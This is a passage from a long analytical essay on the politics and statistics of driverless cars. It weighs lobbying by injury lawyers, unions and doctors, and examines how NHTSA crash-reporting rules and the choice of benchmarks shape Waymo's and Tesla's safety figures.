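The fall in injuries costs the lawyers $4.8 million, and the choice of liability rule affects only another $0.7 million. If a lawyers' association cared only about income and believed it could stop the cars, it would fight every bill that allowed them, whatever the bill said about lawsuits. If it thought the cars were coming anyway, it would focus on the liability rules, because those would determine how much of the remaining income it kept.

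The loss is also less certain than the example suggests. Lawyers with 200 cases would earn as much as before if each case brought in $30,000, five times the old margin. According to Tabarrok, Waymo carries $5 million of liability cover per vehicle, far more than most human drivers carry, so a badly injured person could recover more. In *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, Cowan (2026) tells fellow injury lawyers that the learning curve is steep but "the opportunity is substantial".

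### What the lawyers have lobbied for

No federal driverless-car law had cleared Congress by May 2026, but Waymo was already operating in at least five cities without one, so opposing a federal bill does not necessarily keep the cars off the road. Several of the proposed bills would also have changed who can sue. Most injury claims rest on state law, which a federal law can override (known as preemption).

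In 2018 the Senate was considering AV START, a bill to create the first federal framework for self-driving cars. Committee staff released a new draft on a Monday, and the trial lawyers' association told legislators that one section adequately protected the right to sue under state law. That section also made it harder for companies to force injured people into arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the court. According to Courtney's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*, the association had read the whole bill by Friday and opposed it, arguing that several new sections would harm the rights of consumers, passengers and other road users. It promised to reconsider when a new draft appeared. John Thune, a Republican sponsor, considered the lawyers' support key to winning Democratic votes.

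The association's endorsement on Monday helped a bill that was short of votes, which makes more sense if the lawyers cared mainly about liability than if they wanted only to stop the cars. Friday's reversal is harder to interpret. The association withdrew its support even though it had obtained the language it wanted on lawsuits and arbitration, as a group looking for excuses to delay might do. But the new sections may have restricted claims in other ways, and the emails Courtney quotes do not identify those sections.

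A better test is whether the lawyers support a bill that gives them what they ask for, and Virginia's legislature had such a bill in 2026. Hinkle (2026), speaking for the lawyers' association in *Testimony SB 909 / HB 1295*, objected to two Maryland bills "as drafted" but not to driverless cars on Maryland's roads, and urged the state to copy Virginia's SB 670. Under that bill, a named company would need a state certificate and would be legally responsible for the safe operation of its cars. The bill would also ban compulsory arbitration with passengers and crash victims and let regulators revoke a company's permission to operate.

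Hinkle described SB 670 in one place as recently passed by Virginia's Senate and in another as enacted. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) listed it among stalled bills, while labour groups worked to block such legislation. The lawyers were therefore recommending a bill that would have broadened the use of driverless cars. Praising another state's bill takes little effort, and the testimony does not show how hard the lawyers worked to pass it. Still, a group that opposed all driverless cars would have little reason to offer legislators a model for allowing them.

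Some of the association's lobbying goes beyond lawsuits. Its chief executive, Lipsen (2026), writes in *From driverless cars to pesticide immunity* that in July 2026 it opposed a federal proposal to let driverless cars operate without manual brakes. Lipsen calls the proposal dangerous but doesn't explain what use a brake pedal would be with nobody in the driver's seat. A month earlier, the association had opposed NHTSA's plan to collect less information about crashes involving automated driving. Lawyers can use that information in court, but anyone trying to judge whether the cars are safe also needs it.

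Overall, an interest in liability rules explains this record better than an interest in the number of crashes. The brake proposal is the main exception.

### Are the lawyers' reasons a pretext?

One way to check for a pretext is to see whether people who earn nothing from lawsuits give the same reasons. Brooks (2026), who runs a consumer group called the Center for Auto Safety, testified at a House subcommittee hearing in January 2026 against the SELF DRIVE Act, a draft bill that would override many state rules for driverless cars. Brooks's objections were nearly the same as the lawyers': the bill would weaken state law and let companies impose arbitration and keep their safety evidence in their own files.

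The center describes itself as a member-supported nonprofit and has no evident income from crashes, although its donors may have interests of their own. It also does not oppose technology that prevents crashes. In the same testimony, Brooks criticised carmakers for resisting rules on automatic emergency braking, speeding prevention and the detection of impaired drivers.

Insurers also objected to the bill, although they and injury lawyers are on opposite sides of most claims. Insurance Journal reported that the American Property Casualty Insurance Association opposed it "as currently written" because it would override state laws. NAMIC, the association of mutual insurers, worried that the bill's vague wording could affect state insurance requirements. The insurers had their own reasons to object, since they operate under state insurance rules and wanted data from the vehicles to judge the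 risks. They supported a separate bill that would require companies to report on the safety of their driverless cars.

An objection that consumer advocates and insurers also raise is harder to dismiss as something lawyers invented to protect their fees. But this agreement doesn't show what any of them privately believe. Most of the lawyers' demands in Hinkle's testimony and in Lipsen's *Transportation issues take center stage in Washington* (2026) would help both the public and the lawyers.

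| Demand | Possible benefit to the public | Possible benefit to injury lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| A named company responsible for each car | Victims and police know whom to contact | Every case has a clear defendant |
| No forced arbitration | Disputes and evidence become public | More cases go to court |
| Access to safety information | Outsiders can check companies' claims | More evidence for lawsuits |
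| Power to suspend a whole fleet | A software fault can affect every car | None obvious |

Hinkle's argument for suspending fleets is good, and it would be equally good if a robotaxi company made it, which shows why it helps to judge a demand by its content. The Maryland bills would have let the state suspend the registration of a defective vehicle. Hinkle replied that the same software would go on driving dozens or hundreds of other cars, like a reckless driver who loses one car and takes another the next day.

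The demand on arbitration benefits lawyers most directly, and outsiders can check the facts behind it. Hinkle warned that companies could "quietly bury" arbitration clauses in their terms of service and so keep crash victims out of court. Cowan examined Waymo's terms as of March 2026 and found that account holders agree to arbitrate injury claims against the company. The terms are also written to cover guests who ride with an account holder, but whether a court would enforce this depends on facts such as whether the guest had a chance to read them. Pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars can still go to court if they have no Waymo account.

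Waymo does have an arbitration clause, but it does not cover most victims outside the car. Cowan writes that Waymo presents the clause clearly and requires users to click their agreement. Hinkle did have a reason to worry about arbitration with driverless cars in particular, because they have no driver to sue. A passenger hurt in an ordinary ride-hailing car could sue the driver in court while arbitrating against the company.

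The lawyers are open about their interest in their own income. Lipsen complains of corporate proposals "to end lawyers' practices" as well as to limit Americans' rights. The association also committed to fighting a California ballot initiative, promoted by Uber, that would guarantee people injured in car crashes at least 75% of any settlement and so cap what their lawyers receive. Lipsen argues that victims would then be unable to hire a lawyer. This dispute is over fees and would matter just as much without driverless cars.

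The lawyers are also right that there is a threat to liability. The Mercatus Center's *When the Trial Lawyers Come for the Robot Cars* argues that it may be necessary to limit liability in some way, because excessive lawsuits could derail the technology. Injury lawyers have a financial reason to object to such limits, and so do passengers who might one day need to sue.

### Unions and rival companies

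Lawyers may not be the most important opponents. De Rugy (2026), in *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, repeats Tabarrok's argument but calls lawyers the "junior partners", citing a count by Brian Chau, who runs the policy group Alliance for the Future. In that count, unions accounted for 78% of the organisations opposing driverless cars in some form, 54% of those that lobbied, and close to 70% of the money spent. Chau concedes that the measures are imperfect. Counting organisations may exaggerate the unions' role, because one union can have many local branches, but the spending figure does not have this problem.

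Groups tied to the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, and to the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, campaigned against driverless-car bills across the country in 2026. They cited concerns about job losses, road safety and local control. Bloomberg Government reported that bills stalled in at least eight states, including New York, Oregon, Maryland and Virginia. In February, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew legislation to allow robotaxis in New York City because too few legislators supported it, according to CoMotion's *A Speed Bump for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026).

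More than 4 million Americans drive for a living, so the unions have an obvious motive to oppose driverless cars. De Rugy thinks they overestimate the threat to jobs and compares drivers to bank tellers. Cash machines took over part of the tellers' work, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. The comparison is optimistic for taxi drivers, because driving is most of their job, while tellers had other work to do at the branch.

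Drivers' wages don't depend on how much harm crashes cause, so their unions have the same reason to oppose driverless cars however safe the cars are. Their opposition is therefore little or no evidence about safety.

Companies that want driverless cars can still oppose a particular bill. According to Jewish World Review, Uber plans to combine robotaxis with human drivers and opposes proposed legislation in Washington that it believes would limit this approach. This puts Uber on the same side as some unions. Waymo supports the legislation, and so does Tesla, with reservations. In New Jersey, a proposed law has equipment requirements that could keep Tesla's robotaxis out, which would presumably benefit any competitor that already meets them.

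### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economists use the term "bootleggers and Baptists" for coalitions between people who want a rule for money and people who want it on principle. Bruce Yandle introduced the term in 1983, using laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales as his example. Baptists supported the laws because they believed drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to pass the ban without the Baptists.

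Horpedahl (2021), in *Not-So-Unlikely Coalitions*, writes that a coalition in Yandle's model needs some members who pay for the campaign and others who give it a good public face. The bootleggers need not break any law, since *Blue Laws and Other Cases of Bootlegger Baptist Influence in Beer Regulation* uses the term for anyone who takes political action for narrow economic gain.

*Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* studies real coalitions of this kind in Arkansas, where counties vote on whether to legalise alcohol and campaigns must disclose their funding. Liquor stores in neighbouring counties where alcohol was already legal stood to lose customers if a dry county voted to allow sales, and they provided most of the coalitions' money. Churches sometimes gave money too, and also helped in other ways.

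Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) applies the model to driverless cars. Among the opponents, unions and lawyers have income to protect, while groups like the Center for Auto Safety argue from principle. The supporters fit the model equally well. Driverless-car companies increased their lobbying in Washington early in the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026), and in May they gained support from doctors.

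The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter that 18 other clinicians initially signed. They urged governments to clear a path for driverless cars and to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with evidence-based rules, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue*. Slotkin told Axios that neither he nor Topol is paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in any driverless-car company. Slotkin co-founded a venture firm that invests in health care.

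The letter relies on a study by Waymo's own employees, which covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers had. But the doctors considered it a problem that only Waymo publishes such data, and they asked for standard federal reporting by every company. The Center for Auto Safety and the lawyers' association also want more reporting, so people on both sides of the deployment question agree on this.

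Yandle's model describes who gains from a rule, not whether the rule is good. If closing bars on Sundays prevented drunken accidents, it did so regardless of how much the bootleggers earned. The model also doesn't show that the two groups cooperate. In Arkansas, people could trace the money through disclosure reports. De Rugy reports the unions' share of the spending, but doesn't report that unions or lawyers paid any safety group to take their side.

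### Doctors, hospitals and repair shops

The doctors' letter fits poorly with the theory that people resist losing revenue that depends on harm. Slotkin operates on crash victims and told Axios about treating injured children. Like the dentists who supported fluoridation, some of the signers asked for a measure that would reduce their own work. But twenty clinicians are a tiny, self-selected group, and a neurosurgeon has many patients who were never in a crash. The letter also doesn't commit the signers' hospitals.

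If opponents of driverless cars were mainly protecting their income from crashes, repair shops would have more reason than lawyers to lobby. Property damage from crashes costs about seven times as much as the legal work, although much of that money pays for parts and replacement cars. Medical care costs nearly twice as much as the legal work. Yet Tabarrok and de Rugy name neither repair shops nor hospitals among the opponents.

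That is weak evidence that they have stayed out of the dispute, because a trade association can lobby without a columnist noticing. Federal lobbying disclosures would be a better place to look, since they list the client and usually the bills. A researcher would also have to check what the client asked for. Independent repair shops, for example, could lobby for the REPAIR Act, which would guarantee them access to vehicle data, without taking any position on driverless cars.

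### What a motive can and cannot show

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 70% chance that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, and then learns that a group opposes them. How much this should change the legislator's mind depends on how likely the group would be to oppose the cars if they were safer, and how likely if they were not. The percentages below are invented.

| The group | Chance it opposes safer cars | Chance it opposes more dangerous cars | Legislator's belief afterwards that the cars are safer |
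|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 20% | 80% | 37% |
| Has money at stake but pays some attention to the facts | 60% | 90% | 61% |
| Opposes the cars whatever the facts | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Opposes the cars mainly because they prevent crashes | 90% | 50% | 81% |

The calculation for a group with nothing at stake is:

*(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37*

Some groups, such as a drivers' union, might be motivated to oppose the cars whether or not they are safe. Opposition from such a group is evidence of neither danger nor safety, so it leaves the legislator's belief at 70%.

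A group's opposition is evidence that driverless cars work only if the group opposes them because they work, which is roughly what the commentators believe about lawyers. Dentists' departure from fluoridated counties was evidence that fluoride prevented decay, because those dentists were responding to work they had actually lost. By Tabarrok's account, however, the lawyers began lobbying nearly a decade ago, when there was little driverless driving to learn from. Their opposition then could reflect only their expectations of the technology, which were no better informed than anyone else's.

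A group's motive matters much less when it offers an argument that others can check than when it asks legislators to trust its judgment. The Texas injury lawyer Amy Witherite wants regulators to stop further expansion until companies have validated their cars in all weather conditions, on all types of road and in every realistic situation that human drivers face, according to a press release from Witherite Law Group. A Level 4 car drives itself only under set conditions, so it could never meet this standard, however safe it was within them. Like Philip Morris's threshold for relative risk, the demand would be unsound even if it came from someone with nothing to gain.

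Witherite Law Group's website also cites a study that compares Waymo's serious crashes with those of New York City's professional drivers and concludes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show that it is safer. The firm has an obvious reason to publicise this result, but that does not affect whether the result is correct, which depends on the crash data and on whether those drivers are the right comparison.

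People make the argument from motive against Waymo too. In Dorf on Law's *About Those Driverless Cars and the Political Power Play Behind Them* (2026), Neil Buchanan argues that the company used its "financial muscle" to persuade politicians to approve cars that are not ready. The column compares the death rates of car and air travel but gives no crash rate for Waymo. If motive alone could settle whether the cars are safe, Buchanan's argument and Tabarrok's would prove opposite conclusions. Waymo would want approval whether or not its cars were safe, and a drivers' union would want to block approval either way.

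Tabarrok treats Waymo's financial interest more carefully than the lawyers'. He concedes that the company's evidence is "not fully independent" but accepts it because it is unusually transparent and covers so many miles. Treating the lawyers the same way would mean evaluating their proposed amendments instead of rejecting them because lawyers earn money from crashes.

Knowing someone's motive is most useful for deciding what to check first, because people with money at stake are more likely to leave out facts that hurt their case. Hinkle's testimony contains nothing about how often driverless cars crash compared with human drivers, or how many people might be injured while Maryland waited for a better bill. Waymo has an incentive to make its crash rate look low, so the first things to check in its figures are which crashes it counts and which human drivers it compares its cars with.

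## What counts as a crash, and how true figures can mislead

Waymo's crash rates are calculated from reports that the company writes and must send to the federal government. Most independent studies of driverless cars use the same reports. The rule that requires these reports, the Standing General Order, defines a crash much more broadly than police do for human drivers, so a bump that counts as a crash for a robotaxi can go unrecorded for a human driver.

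### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to companies the agency has listed, including ordinary carmakers and robotaxi operators. They must report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to its end. A crash is any impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. It can count even if the automated car touches nothing, for example if the car brakes suddenly and two vehicles behind it collide.

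Under the 30-second window, a company must count a crash even if the software handed over control just before impact. The count also includes some crashes that happened while a person was driving.

| What happened | Driverless car | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
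| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | Report the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Report the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The $1,000 threshold took effect on June 16, 2025. Before that, operators of driverless cars had to report damage of any amount, and IIHS gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The amendment probably removed many reports, because driverless cars are often standing still when something hits them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full paper behind the IIHS findings, counted 736 crashes of Level 4 cars from 2021 to 2024, and the car had stopped before impact in 429 of them.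 A chart of crash reports covering dates before and after the change could therefore show a fall even if the cars drove exactly as before.

The amendment also ended most duplicate reports and the scheduled updates that companies had to file. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the amendment kept the order's basic structure but significantly eased some duties. A company that reports late or untruthfully still risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

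Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, which is the company's written account of the crash. The agency withholds the text while it considers the request.

The order does not require companies to report mileage. NHTSA wrote it to find defects, and a single report of failed steering can justify an investigation no matter how far the cars have driven. On its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, where it publishes the data, NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted the counts for mileage or fleet size. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats incident reports as a way to watch for safety problems, but treats studies that include mileage as stronger evidence for comparisons.

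### The crashes that human drivers never report

About half of human drivers' crashes, and a third of those with injuries, don't appear in police records. Some fall below the legal threshold for reporting, which was $300 of damage in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas during the IIHS study. Others go unreported because drivers want to avoid a higher insurance premium. A robotaxi company has cameras on every car and can be fined for not reporting a crash, so far fewer of its crashes go unreported.

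Because 32% of injury crashes go unreported, Waymo's researchers multiply the human injury rate by 1 ÷ 0.68, or 1.47. The correction for minor crashes is more sensitive to the estimated share that goes unreported. Waymo's safety page puts that share at 60% of property-damage crashes in one place and 69.7% in another, citing the same federal study both times. The police count is multiplied by 2.5 if the share is 60% and by 3.3 if it is 69.7%. One of the percentages is presumably a misprint, but neither affects the company's main results, which concern injuries and airbag deployments.

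The alternative is to remove the minor crashes from the driverless count. Teoh and colleagues read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the 736 crashes. This method avoids guessing how many crashes people don't report, but it depends on the researchers' judgement and on what the operator chose to write.

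### The choices behind a crash statistic

The count depends most on how severe a crash must be to be included. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. An analyst might try to exclude such contacts by counting only crashes after which a vehicle was towed. But Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was, because operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself even if the damage is slight. When tows of either vehicle were included, backing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for humans. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious backing crashes remained.

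Waymo's crash figures and the human benchmark both include crashes regardless of fault, which can seem unfair to the company. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* describes a pile-up that injured pedestrians and people in other cars but nobody in the Waymo. Of the company's first 22 injury crashes, this was the only one Waymo classed as serious. Excluding crashes caused by other drivers would require someone to assign fault in thousands of human crashes as well, and the main evidence of fault in driverless crashes is the operator's own account. Jang tested how much that account matters. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but a language model reading the narratives identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7.

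Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so an analyst must include or exclude them on both sides of a comparison. It also matters whether a human was supervising, since a test driver can prevent a crash that the software would have had. Supervised and driverless crashes are hard to separate in the federal files because companies record driverless cars differently. Waymo enters "none" as the operator, while Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped running robotaxis in 2023, entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 produced 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, so an analyst who used that filter could mistake a study of Waymo for a study of the whole industry.

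Duplicate records can also inflate the total. Teoh and colleagues found that their initial 1,692 records described 977 incidents, because companies had filed updates and two companies sometimes reported the same crash.

The comparison group can include drunk drivers and old cars, or leave them out. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims than all human-driven vehicles and 86% fewer than recent human-driven models. These rounded figures imply that the recent models had roughly 15% fewer claims than human-driven vehicles overall.

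Finally, the analyst has to count crashes the same way for robotaxis and human drivers. In 2022, the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, and all vehicles together drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Compared with 1.9, a fleet that drove as well as the average human would look 78% more dangerous.

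### Two accurate headlines from one invented fleet

Suppose a driverless fleet drives 20 million miles in a city in one year. The last two rows show how many crashes average human drivers would have over the same distance on the same streets.

| | Number | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash records for the fleet | 120 | 6.0 |
| Separate crashes | 100 | 5.0 |
| Crashes worth reporting to the police | 40 | 2.0 |
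| Crashes worth reporting that the fleet caused | 15 | 0.75 |
| Human drivers: crashes worth reporting | 50 | 2.5 |
| Human drivers: crashes worth reporting that they caused | 25 | 1.25 |

An opponent can write "Robotaxis generate crash reports at more than twice the human rate", since 6.0 is 2.4 times 2.5. A supporter can write "Robotaxis cause 70% fewer crashes than human drivers have", since 0.75 is 30% of 2.5. Both sentences are true, but they compare different kinds of crashes. The opponent counts every robotaxi report, including scrapes and duplicates, but only the human crashes serious enough to involve the police. The supporter excludes crashes caused by other people from the robotaxi figure but not from the human one.

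In a like-for-like comparison with human drivers, the fleet had 20% fewer crashes worth reporting and caused 40% fewer. The 20% difference could still be luck, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have 40 or fewer such crashes about one year in twelve.

If the fleet is growing, the opponent can also cite the increase in total crash reports. Suppose the fleet drove 5 million miles the year before and produced 40 records. The headline "Robotaxi crash reports triple in a year" would be accurate, although the rate fell from 8 to 6 records per million miles.

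### How companies improve their numbers

Waymo says its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). That is true only of the worst crashes. Through June 2026, its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with the 58 expected from its human benchmark. Crashes with any injury were reduced by 82%, which makes the cars between five and six times safer. For all crashes worth reporting to the police, the independent IIHS estimate is a 68% reduction, which makes them about three times safer. Serious injuries matter most, so Waymo has a reason to emphasise them besides the flattering number, but readers can't tell from the slogan which crashes it refers to.

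Tesla's choice of comparison group was more misleading. For years, its quarterly safety reports compared the miles driven per crash with Autopilot, its driver assistance system, to the lower figures for Teslas without it and for all American cars. Owners used Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile with or without it, while the other two groups included far more city driving. The national average also included old cars without automatic emergency braking. Like any Level 2 record, the Autopilot figure could not show how safe the car would be without a driver.

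Tesla also withholds details that outsiders would need to judge individual crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. The company's data showed driver assistance as engaged, but other information was redacted. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes cars that had been stationary in live traffic lanes, for reasons Tesla redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same concern about what the public can learn from the federal records.

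The order lets companies request these redactions, and companies other than Tesla use them too. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the narratives they read were missing some text, and a few were redacted entirely. The redactions do not show that Tesla's software caused the deaths. Under the order, a system counts as "engaged" even if an attempt to switch it on in the 30 seconds before the crash failed. Without the narrative, an outsider often cannot tell a software failure from a driver's mistake, and Tesla can dispute any conclusion using information that only it and NHTSA have.

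Companies sometimes withhold information from people entitled to see it. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, gave a Senate committee two examples in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026). One was a 2019 crash in which a driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance went through a stop sign and hit two people, killing one. Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash. After an independent computer expert recovered the data from the car, Tesla acknowledged that it had a copy on its servers. A jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages, and in February 2026 a judge upheld the full $243 million verdict.

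In the other example, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in 2023 after a human driver had struck her. Cruise showed regulators video of the first impact but did not mention that its car had then dragged her about 20 feet. It later admitted to submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Smith calls some companies' handling of such data "at best, sloppy". Both cases became known because someone outside the company could eventually check its account, which is harder when a crash doesn't lead to a lawsuit or an investigation.

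### How critics make the numbers worse

Raw crash counts are the easiest figures to mislead with, because the government publishes them every month. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Each death deserves investigation, but without mileage figures, the record may only mean that more people used the system. Raw counts also make companies that collect good data look worse. NHTSA warns that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain.

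Counting minor contacts as crashes can reverse a result. Teoh and colleagues' data include 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same places had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. A critic could use these figures to claim that Waymo cars crash 83% more often than human drivers. But only 64 of the 372 crashes were serious enough that a person might have called the police. IIHS used those 64 for its comparison and reported 68% fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers.

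A similar mismatch can occur with deaths. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* criticises a Bloomberg article by David Zipper for comparing miles per death among human drivers with miles per involvement in a fatal crash for Waymo. This comparison makes Waymo look worse because most fatal crashes that involve a robotaxi also involve other vehicles. The Argument's piece also accuses Zipper of converting 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles into one death per 123 million miles, when dividing 100 million by 1.26 gives about 80 million. The writer discloses that their wife works at Google, a sister company of Waymo, but readers can check this calculation themselves.

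A striking incident may be evidence of a defect even if it can't establish the crash rate. Zipper mentioned self-driving cars that drove into floodwater and through an active crime scene. The Argument replies that the important question is how often the cars do something dangerous that a human would not, compared with how often they avoid a human mistake. That is the right question for deciding whether the cars reduce injuries overall, but a regulator must also consider individual defects, because every car in a fleet can share the same fault. For example, Waymo should fix the fault that led its cars to drive past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, whatever the fleet's overall crash rate. The company issued a recall in December 2025, but further incidents followed.

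Crash statistics also omit some problems. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). Such delays rarely appear in the federal data because they don't involve a collision. Smith raises a related case from December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic signals in San Francisco and Waymo's cars added to the gridlock because too many of them sent help requests to the company's remote staff at once.

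### The strongest criticism of Waymo's figures

Waymo's injury rate would be lower than the human rate even if its cars crashed as often and as hard, because empty robotaxis have no occupants to injure. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, made this argument in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee in early 2026. Its president, Cathy Chase, wrote that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involve no passengers, and that it is "incongruous" to claim a safety benefit from those crashes if the purpose of the cars is to carry people.

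Independent researchers agree that empty cars bias the injury figures. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in crashes serious enough to report had nobody inside, and called this a statistical bias. Jang measured the effect across driverless companies. Among the more serious crashes, 44% caused an injury when someone was in the driverless car and 14% when it was empty, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Jang studied how bad crashes were once they had happened, so the 42% does not apply to Waymo's overall safety advantage, most of which could come from having fewer crashes.

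Waymo accepts that empty cars explain part of the benefit, but says that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, such as cyclists and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82% less frequent than in the human benchmark, the same reduction as for injury crashes. If empty cars explained most of the reduction in injury crashes, the reduction in airbag crashes should have been much smaller.

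A rough calculation supports the reply. In Jang's data, crashes with someone in the driverless car caused injuries 1.56 times as often as driverless crashes overall. Multiplying Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 per million miles by 1.56 gives 1.04, which is 72% below its human benchmark of 3.77. A harsher method would divide all of Waymo's injury crashes by only the miles driven with a passenger. If those are half of all miles, the rate becomes 1.34, or 64% below the benchmark. This method is probably too harsh, since human taxi drivers also cover many miles without a passenger. The criticism is correct and reduces Waymo's advantage, but most of it remains.

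The group's letter makes a weaker point about rear-end crashes, which it says are about 80% of Waymo's total and only 30% of the human total. Teoh and colleagues classified 36% of all Level 4 crashes as front-to-rear, so the group may have used a broader definition, such as any damage to the back of the car. A high share also doesn't imply a high rate. By Waymo's count, it had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169. These collisions still make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% of the human benchmark's, because other kinds of crash fell even more.

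Another serious criticism concerns who does the analysis. Henry Liu, one of the experts in Zipper's article, said he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of driverless-car safety and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, and Timothy Lee of Understanding AI told The Argument that he could think of nothing obvious missing from its crash statistics. But Lee agreed that the results would be more credible if someone else had produced them. The IIHS study has since answered part of that objection, though it too relies on Waymo's mileage and on narratives Waymo wrote.

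### When a demand for more miles is fair

Several critics argue that Waymo has driven too few miles to be compared with human drivers. A *Letter to the Editor* on a child-safety group's website called it "preposterous" to compare 33 million Waymo miles with the more than 3 trillion that Americans drove in 2023. Shaun Kildare, research director of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called Waymo's later total "kind of a drop in the bucket". Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* also objected to the different sizes of the data sets.

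The uncertainty in a comparison with human drivers comes almost entirely from the smaller group, and depends on how many crashes that group had and how large the difference is. Waymo's cars had 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 117. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 59% to 80%, and would be almost the same whether the human benchmark came from 100 million miles or several trillion.

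The demand is sound for deaths, which are much rarer. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be in about 6 over the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven by June 2026. If Waymo's cars halved the risk, they would be in about 3, but drivers no safer than average would also be in 3 or fewer about one time in seven. Over 730 million miles, average drivers would be in about 16 and Waymo's cars in about 8, a difference that luck alone would rarely produce. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would reach 730 million in a little over two more years.

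Judging how safe a system is in new conditions also requires miles driven in those conditions. Waymo's cities have had almost no snow, and it has driven too little on freeways to compare its crash rate there with that of human drivers. Its record on dry streets in Phoenix is weak evidence of how safely it would drive in a blizzard, no matter how many miles that record covers.

A reasonable demand for more evidence therefore specifies the outcome, the conditions, and how many miles would be enough. A critic who only asks for more can repeat the request after every update. The critics quoted here are different people who wrote at different times, so their statements do not show that any of them raised the requirement after Waymo had met it. But they might not apply the same requirement to bad results. If Waymo's cars had injured people at twice the human rate over those 33 million miles, few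 safety campaigners would have called the comparison preposterous.

Asking for a higher standard than the human average is different from disputing the evidence. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the IIHS result and argues that "safer than humans" is not good enough. Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below the human average does not make a deployment safe, because that average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Someone who takes this position is changing the requirement only if they had earlier agreed to accept the human average.

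Companies can also exploit an open-ended requirement. Waymo has published a human benchmark for fatal crashes and says it will report its own rate separately once it has driven far enough for a meaningful comparison, but it has not said on its safety page how many miles that will take. If it named the number now, it could not wait for a favourable result before reporting, and its critics would know when to judge it.

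## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

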